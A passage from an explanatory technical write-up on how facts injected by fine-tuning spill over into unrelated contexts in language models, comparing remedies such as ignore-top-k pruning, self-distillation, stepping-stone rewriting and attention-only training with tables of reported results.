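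The order probably matters because new facts can undo the corrections made by known facts that came before them. In a random order, new facts keep arriving after most of the known ones, whereas known facts placed at the end of training have nothing after them. When the Outlandish experiments include the injected text in every batch, they resemble the less favorable random order, because that text is also in the last batch before the test.

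The scores for KnownPatch cover only old facts, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model retained after the final stage, which would matter a lot to a developer trying to add them. However, facts that conflict with common knowledge proved durable in the earlier workshop study from the group behind Outlandish, so a short patch might reduce the spillover from one such fact without erasing the fact itself.

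### Weaker spread or weaker learning?

Any remedy that prevents a model from learning a fact will also prevent the fact from spreading. Training on fewer documents seems to reduce spread mainly by weakening learning, since salience and belief fall together. The result for Llama 3.2 1B is ambiguous because, although its traces disappeared, part of the improvement may also have come from weaker learning.

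The other results are harder to explain in this way. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model, web text and the masked tag reduced unprompted mentions while belief stayed about the same. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on only 8,000 fact documents and added increasing amounts of web text, the internal traces weakened but belief held up. One of the belief tests was already near its maximum for many models, so it could have missed a small loss, but the researchers also used harder tests. On balance, mixing seems to weaken the spread itself, at least the kind that makes a model bring up a subject too often.

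Priming from a single text occurred even though the Outlandish batches contained seven ordinary examples for each copy of the fact, a higher proportion of ordinary text than in any mix that Minder and colleagues tried. When Sun and colleagues spaced the text out to one example in 400, surprise still predicted the amount of priming.

The small amount of ordinary text may be part of the reason. In an Alpaca run of 20 batches, the model trains on 140 other examples, compared with tens of thousands of web documents in the experiments on salience. Few of those 140 examples are likely to contain a phrase that calls for a color, so the model has little chance to learn that "vermilion" doesn't belong there.

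Ordinary text also corrects small errors only weakly. When a training text has some other color, the error signal pushes "vermilion" down by the probability the model gives it. If the model predicts all the usual colors at the right rates, the pushes on them cancel out over many examples, leaving a downward push on "vermilion" about as large as its excess probability. The table compares this with the upward push from the injected text, again assuming that 40 percent of that push leaks into other contexts.

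| Probability of "vermilion" where it doesn't belong | Average downward push from one ordinary color phrase | Phrases needed to cancel one push from the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 or 2 |

A keyword whose probability has risen from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a priming ratio of 100, yet training on ordinary text barely lowers that probability. A model that assigns cakes a 5 percent probability in unrelated text makes a much larger error, and does so at many positions in every web page. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores Adam's rescaling, but it suggests why mixing in other material can stop a model from constantly mentioning cakes while barely reducing a hundredfold increase in a rare word's probability.

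Known facts about colors should work better than random text at reducing priming. Training on a sentence such as "The color of sand is gray" makes "gray" more likely after "The color of sand is" and makes every other color, including "vermilion", less likely. Following KnownPatch, a developer could put a few dozen such sentences after the last copy of the injected text. A fair test would measure priming on objects that the sentences don't mention, such as skin or polluted water, and check that the model still associates joy with vermilion.

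## Changing the weight update instead of the text

A developer can also keep the training data unchanged and alter the weight update, either by correcting the weights after training or by restricting how they change during training. Sun and colleagues tested one such correction on Outlandish texts. It reduced priming more than rewriting the text did in PaLM 2 and Gemma, and about as much in Llama.

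### Ignore-top-k pruning

The correction, ignore-top-k pruning, has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights before training.
2. Train as usual, here for 20 steps with the injected text in every batch.
3. Subtract the saved weights from the trained ones to get the change in each weight.
4. Set the largest *k* percent of the changes to zero and keep the rest.

new weight = saved weight + m × (trained weight − saved weight)

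Here m is 0 for the largest *k* percent of changes in each group of weights and 1 for the rest. In the main tests, *k* was 8.

Removing the largest changes in a weight update is the reverse of normal practice, and Sun and colleagues found the method by accident. Earlier work on merging models had shown that the largest 10 percent of the changes can be enough to preserve a model's performance on a task, so they kept only the largest 15 percent of the changes in PaLM 2. Both memorization and priming remained. When they instead kept only the next 15 percent, or the 15 percent after that, priming fell, so they tried removing the largest changes and keeping everything else.

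Removing the largest 4 percent of the weight updates reduced priming only mildly. Removing the largest 8 percent lowered the median priming score by 96 percent in PaLM 2, about 70 percent in Gemma-2b and about 50 percent in Llama-7b. Memorization stayed largely intact, and next-word prediction on Wikipedia did not get worse. Sun and colleagues chose 8 percent based on the PaLM 2 results, so a different share might work better in the other two models.

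In PaLM 2, this is a larger drop than the 75 percent from stepping-stone rewriting. But Sun and colleagues tested rewriting on the texts that primed most, so the two percentages don't come from a direct comparison.

Pruning may also have weakened the fact's useful transfer to other wordings. This transfer tends to occur alongside priming, and the memorization score doesn't measure it.

### Why removing the largest changes might work

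Sun and colleagues call the mechanism puzzling. They suggest a link to clipping, a technique from privacy research that limits how much any one example can change a model.

With Adam at a learning rate of 0.00005, a weight that moves in the same direction for 20 steps changes by about 0.001, while one whose direction varies at random changes by only about 0.0002. The largest changes should therefore be in weights that nearly every batch pushed the same way. Many of those pushes probably came from the injected text, because it was in every batch while the other seven examples kept changing. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why memorization survived.

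Memorization may survive partly because of overtraining. Suppose that training continued until "vermilion" had a probability of 0.9999 in its own text, and that 40 percent of the gain in log-odds leaked elsewhere, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that every weight change is then shrunk uniformly by 40 percent, and that the log-odds shrink in proportion.

| Stage | Probability in its own text | Probability elsewhere | Priming ratio |
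|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| After training | 0.9999 | 0.038 | 3,800 |
| After shrinking the update | 0.72 | 0.0014 | 140 |

With ignore-top-k pruning, the priming ratio falls by 96 percent, while the memorization score falls only from about 100,000 to 72,000. The result looks selective because the probability in the text was close to its ceiling and the probability elsewhere was not, so a smaller update could produce much the same pattern.

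The experiments with 15 percent slices don't rule this out. The slice with the largest changes preserved priming and the lower slices reduced it, but the lower slices also contained smaller changes. Two useful controls would be shrinking the whole update to the size of the pruned one and removing a random 8 percent of the changes. Sun and colleagues report neither. Stopping training a few steps earlier would be an even simpler comparison.

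### The 2024 result

The group's earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, seems to contradict the pruning result. In that study, removing the largest 20 percent of the weight changes caused by a false claim erased the model's memory of the claim's keywords, while removing the smallest 90 percent left the memory in place.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
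| Model | PaLM with 8 billion weights | PaLM 2, Gemma-2b, Llama-7b |
| Injected text | A false claim with four to six keywords | A short text with one keyword |
| Training length | 10,000 to 15,000 steps | 20 steps |
| Pruned update | Changes from the claim alone | Changes from the text and the other examples |
| Share removed | Largest 20 percent | Largest 8 percent |
| Measure of memory | Whether the keyword is the top prediction | How many times likelier the keyword became |
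| Result | Memory erased | Memory largely intact |

The difference could come from how much of the update was removed. If the changes ranked between the top 8 and top 20 percent are enough to store the fact, the model would still learn it with the top 8 percent removed, but not with the top 20 percent removed.

The measures could also make similar outcomes look different. Suppose pruning lowers a keyword's probability in its own text from nearly 1 to 0.3, and another word now has 0.4. The keyword's accuracy is zero because it is no longer the top prediction, but if its probability was 0.00001 before the model learned the text, its memorization score is still 30,000.

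To reconcile the studies, researchers could take one model and prune its weight changes, raising the share removed from 0 to 20 percent or more. They would do this once with the changes from the fact alone and once with the combined changes. At each level they would need to record the keyword's probability, whether it is the top prediction, and the priming score. The 2024 study didn't measure priming after pruning.

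The paper contained a second pruning experiment, meant to protect a model from false text in its training data. Every 500 steps, the researchers kept only the largest 15 percent of the combined weight changes from training on the claim and on Alpaca. The model's accuracy on the claim's keywords fell to nearly zero, while its performance on Alpaca was largely unaffected. In the 2025 study, however, keeping the largest 15 percent preserved the fact.

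How often the fact appeared in training probably explains this. In 2024 the claim appeared once every 25 to 800 steps, so most of the large weight changes came from Alpaca. In 2025 the injected text was in all 20 batches, so its changes could be among the largest. The changes from the claim and from Alpaca also pointed in almost unrelated directions in 2024, with a cosine similarity of 0.003. The changes from two successive blocks of training on the same claim had a similarity of 0.88.

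If this is right, ignore-top-k pruning wouldn't suit a fact that appears once in a large training set. The largest weight changes would mostly come from the other material, so pruning would damage what the developer wanted to keep and might not affect the fact's own update. To use pruning, the developer would have to train on the fact in a short separate run.

### Self-distillation

Another approach limits how far the model's predictions may drift during training. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model (the teacher) restrains the version still being trained (the student). Their experiments taught models thousands of facts at once:

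1. Train the model for one pass on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy as the teacher.
3. Continue training the student on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions on the same texts.

loss = next-token loss + λ × average KL(teacher ‖ student)

The average is over token positions, and λ, set to 1 here, controls the strength of the penalty. The method needs no data from the model's original training.

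The student can still learn new facts under the penalty, even though the teacher's predictions don't reflect them. With λ at 1, the loss for a single token is lowest when the student's distribution is halfway between the teacher's distribution and one that puts all the probability on the correct token. In the four-color example, "vermilion" would end at about 50 percent and "yellow" at 45, so the new answer would become the most likely while the old one kept half its probability. Kaplan and colleagues also sharpened both distributions before comparing them. With their setting, the new answer would end at about 63 percent if the teacher had put all its probability on another answer.

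Under ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 94.6 percent of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell about 15 points from its peak. With self-distillation, it learned 93.4 percent of the new facts and its accuracy on the known ones fell about 2 points. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the loss relative to training on known facts only was 11 or 12 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2 to 3 points with self-distillation.

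When Kaplan and colleagues used the original model, which had not yet learned the question format, as the teacher, the student learned new facts more slowly and kept fewer old ones. A stronger penalty protected old facts better but also slowed learning of new ones.

### Why limiting the weights didn't work

Penalties on the weights had much less effect. The table gives the best result for each method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes more heavily in weights that seem important for old facts.

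| Method | Known facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

With a much stronger version of elastic weight consolidation, the model kept 86.9 percent of the known facts but learned only 44.4 percent of the new ones.

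In the associative-memory formula, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the memory matrix by an amount that depends on the answer and on the length of Bergadena's key. The damage to the model's answer about Milan also depends on how much the two keys overlap. A new place whose key overlaps little with Milan's can require an equally large weight change but do little damage to that answer. A penalty on distance is the same for both changes, so it restrains harmless learning as much as harmful learning.

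A penalty on predictions applies to the logits, where the interference shows up. Milan wasn't in the training data, but other real places were, and their keys overlap with Milan's. Keeping the predictions for those places stable therefore helps protect the predictions for Milan.

This protection might be weaker against priming from a single fact. Few of the other examples in an Outlandish batch call for a color, so the penalty would rarely apply to text like the sentence about sand. The KL divergence also barely changes even when the probability of a rare word like "vermilion" rises a hundredfold.

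Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues adds to this doubt. They limited the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, which protected old facts almost as well as the full penalty did. Using 76 random tokens gave no protection. Old facts evidently depend on the relative probabilities of the plausible answers. Under the restricted penalty, a keyword outside the top 76 could become much more likely without being penalized. No one seems to have measured priming scores under self-distillation, and the Outlandish texts would be a natural place to start.

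### Training only the attention layers

A developer may want a model to learn a style or format from training data without learning the facts in it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by training some weights and freezing the rest. These models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

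| Weights trained in Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned (percent) | Known facts still correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All feed-forward weights | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward input matrices | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward output matrix | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| All attention weights | 1.0 | 93.1 |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. It kept the old facts because it had learned hardly anything new that could interfere with them. The two partial feed-forward rows show the same tradeoff at intermediate levels, so the protection seems to come more from limiting what the model learns than from anything special about attention.

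The result also depends on the model. In the larger Llama and Qwen models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to limit training to one of the attention matrices to prevent it.

They then fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, where facts appear only in passing. By the end, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the best level in any run after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below it with self-distillation and 0.9 points below it with attention-only training. A judge model rated the model's answers above reference answers in 50.5 percent of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3 percent after self-distillation and 47.2 percent after attention-only training, up from about 39 percent before training. Differences of a point or two are within the noise, so compared with ordinary fine-tuning, attention-only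 training probably lowered answer quality slightly and self-distillation probably didn't lower it.

Attention-only training is unsuitable for teaching a model the fact about joy and vermilion, because it suppresses learning of the fact itself. It might be useful when a surprising statement is an error in the data, as might entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which also suppresses learning from such statements. However, the tests used thousands of facts, and a model might still learn a single text repeated in every batch.

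### Choosing weights by what they are used for

Ignore-top-k pruning selects weights by how much they changed. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, selected them by how specifically the new fact uses them. Their model, with 1.3 billion weights, has a memory layer of a million slots in place of one feed-forward layer, and each token retrieves only a few dozen slots at a time. For each batch, they scored every slot:

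score = share of the batch's retrievals × log[ (B + 1) / (b + 1) ]

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches in which the slot was active. A slot that was active in every ordinary batch scores zero, however often the new fact activates it. The researchers trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze the rest of the model.

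The researchers taught the model with the memory layer 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with rewordings of a single fact. Its score on a different set of trivia questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and 71 percent with LoRA. The model with the memory layer also learned more of the new facts. When the researchers ranked slots only by how often the new fact used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more, so avoiding commonly used slots reduces forgetting.

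This procedure leaves the readout row for "vermilion" unchanged, so the word can't spread through changes to that row. This doesn't guarantee low priming, because a slot that stores a color for joy might also be active for sand. Most existing models have no memory layer, but Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to a small pretrained Qwen model and again found little forgetting.

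### How the remedies compare

The table includes the remedies from earlier sections and the method Palit and colleagues used to recover old facts, which is to remove the strongest direction from each weight change.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on spillover | Cost or limit | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | The injected text | Median priming down 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama | Related words may spread instead | One fact |
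| Varied wording | The text of new facts | 44–48% correct on an earlier fact, instead of 8–9% | General ability still falls | Many facts in sequence |
| Web text and a masked tag | The surrounding data | Unprompted mentions only somewhat above the original level | Tens of thousands of extra documents | One fact in 40,000 documents |
| Known facts at the end | The surrounding data | Most lost accuracy regained | Retention of new facts not measured | Many facts |
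| Leaving out improbable tokens | The loss | 2.9% loss on other tasks, instead of 38.2% | Blocks the surprising word | Many examples |
| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | The loss | A third to three quarters of the lost ability avoided | Suppresses facts that contradict confident predictions | Many examples |
| Self-distillation | The loss | 2-point loss on known facts, instead of 15 | About 1 point fewer new facts; extra computation for the teacher | Many facts |
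| Attention-only training | Which weights train | 93% of known facts correct, instead of 78% | Blocks new facts | Many facts |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Which weights train | 11% loss on other trivia, instead of 89% | Needs memory layers | Many facts in sequence |
| Ignore-top-k pruning | The finished update | Median priming down 96% in PaLM 2, 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama | Transfer to new wordings not measured | One fact |
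| Keeping only the largest changes | The update, every 500 steps | Injected fact erased; priming not measured | Removes the fact | One fact |
| Removing the strongest direction | The finished update | 70–88% of old facts recalled, instead of 28–55% | Weaker recall of new facts | Many facts |

Only stepping-stone rewriting and ignore-top-k pruning have results for priming from a single text, and both results come from the same research group. The other percentages in the table measure different kinds of damage, often from much harsher training, so a larger percentage doesn't mean a remedy works better.

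Rewriting and pruning could also be combined, since rewriting happens before training and pruning happens after it. The combination might achieve less than the separate figures suggest. With a stepping-stone text, the model has less to learn about the keyword, so there may be little priming left for pruning to remove, and the weight changes that pruning deletes may come from learning words such as "red-orange".
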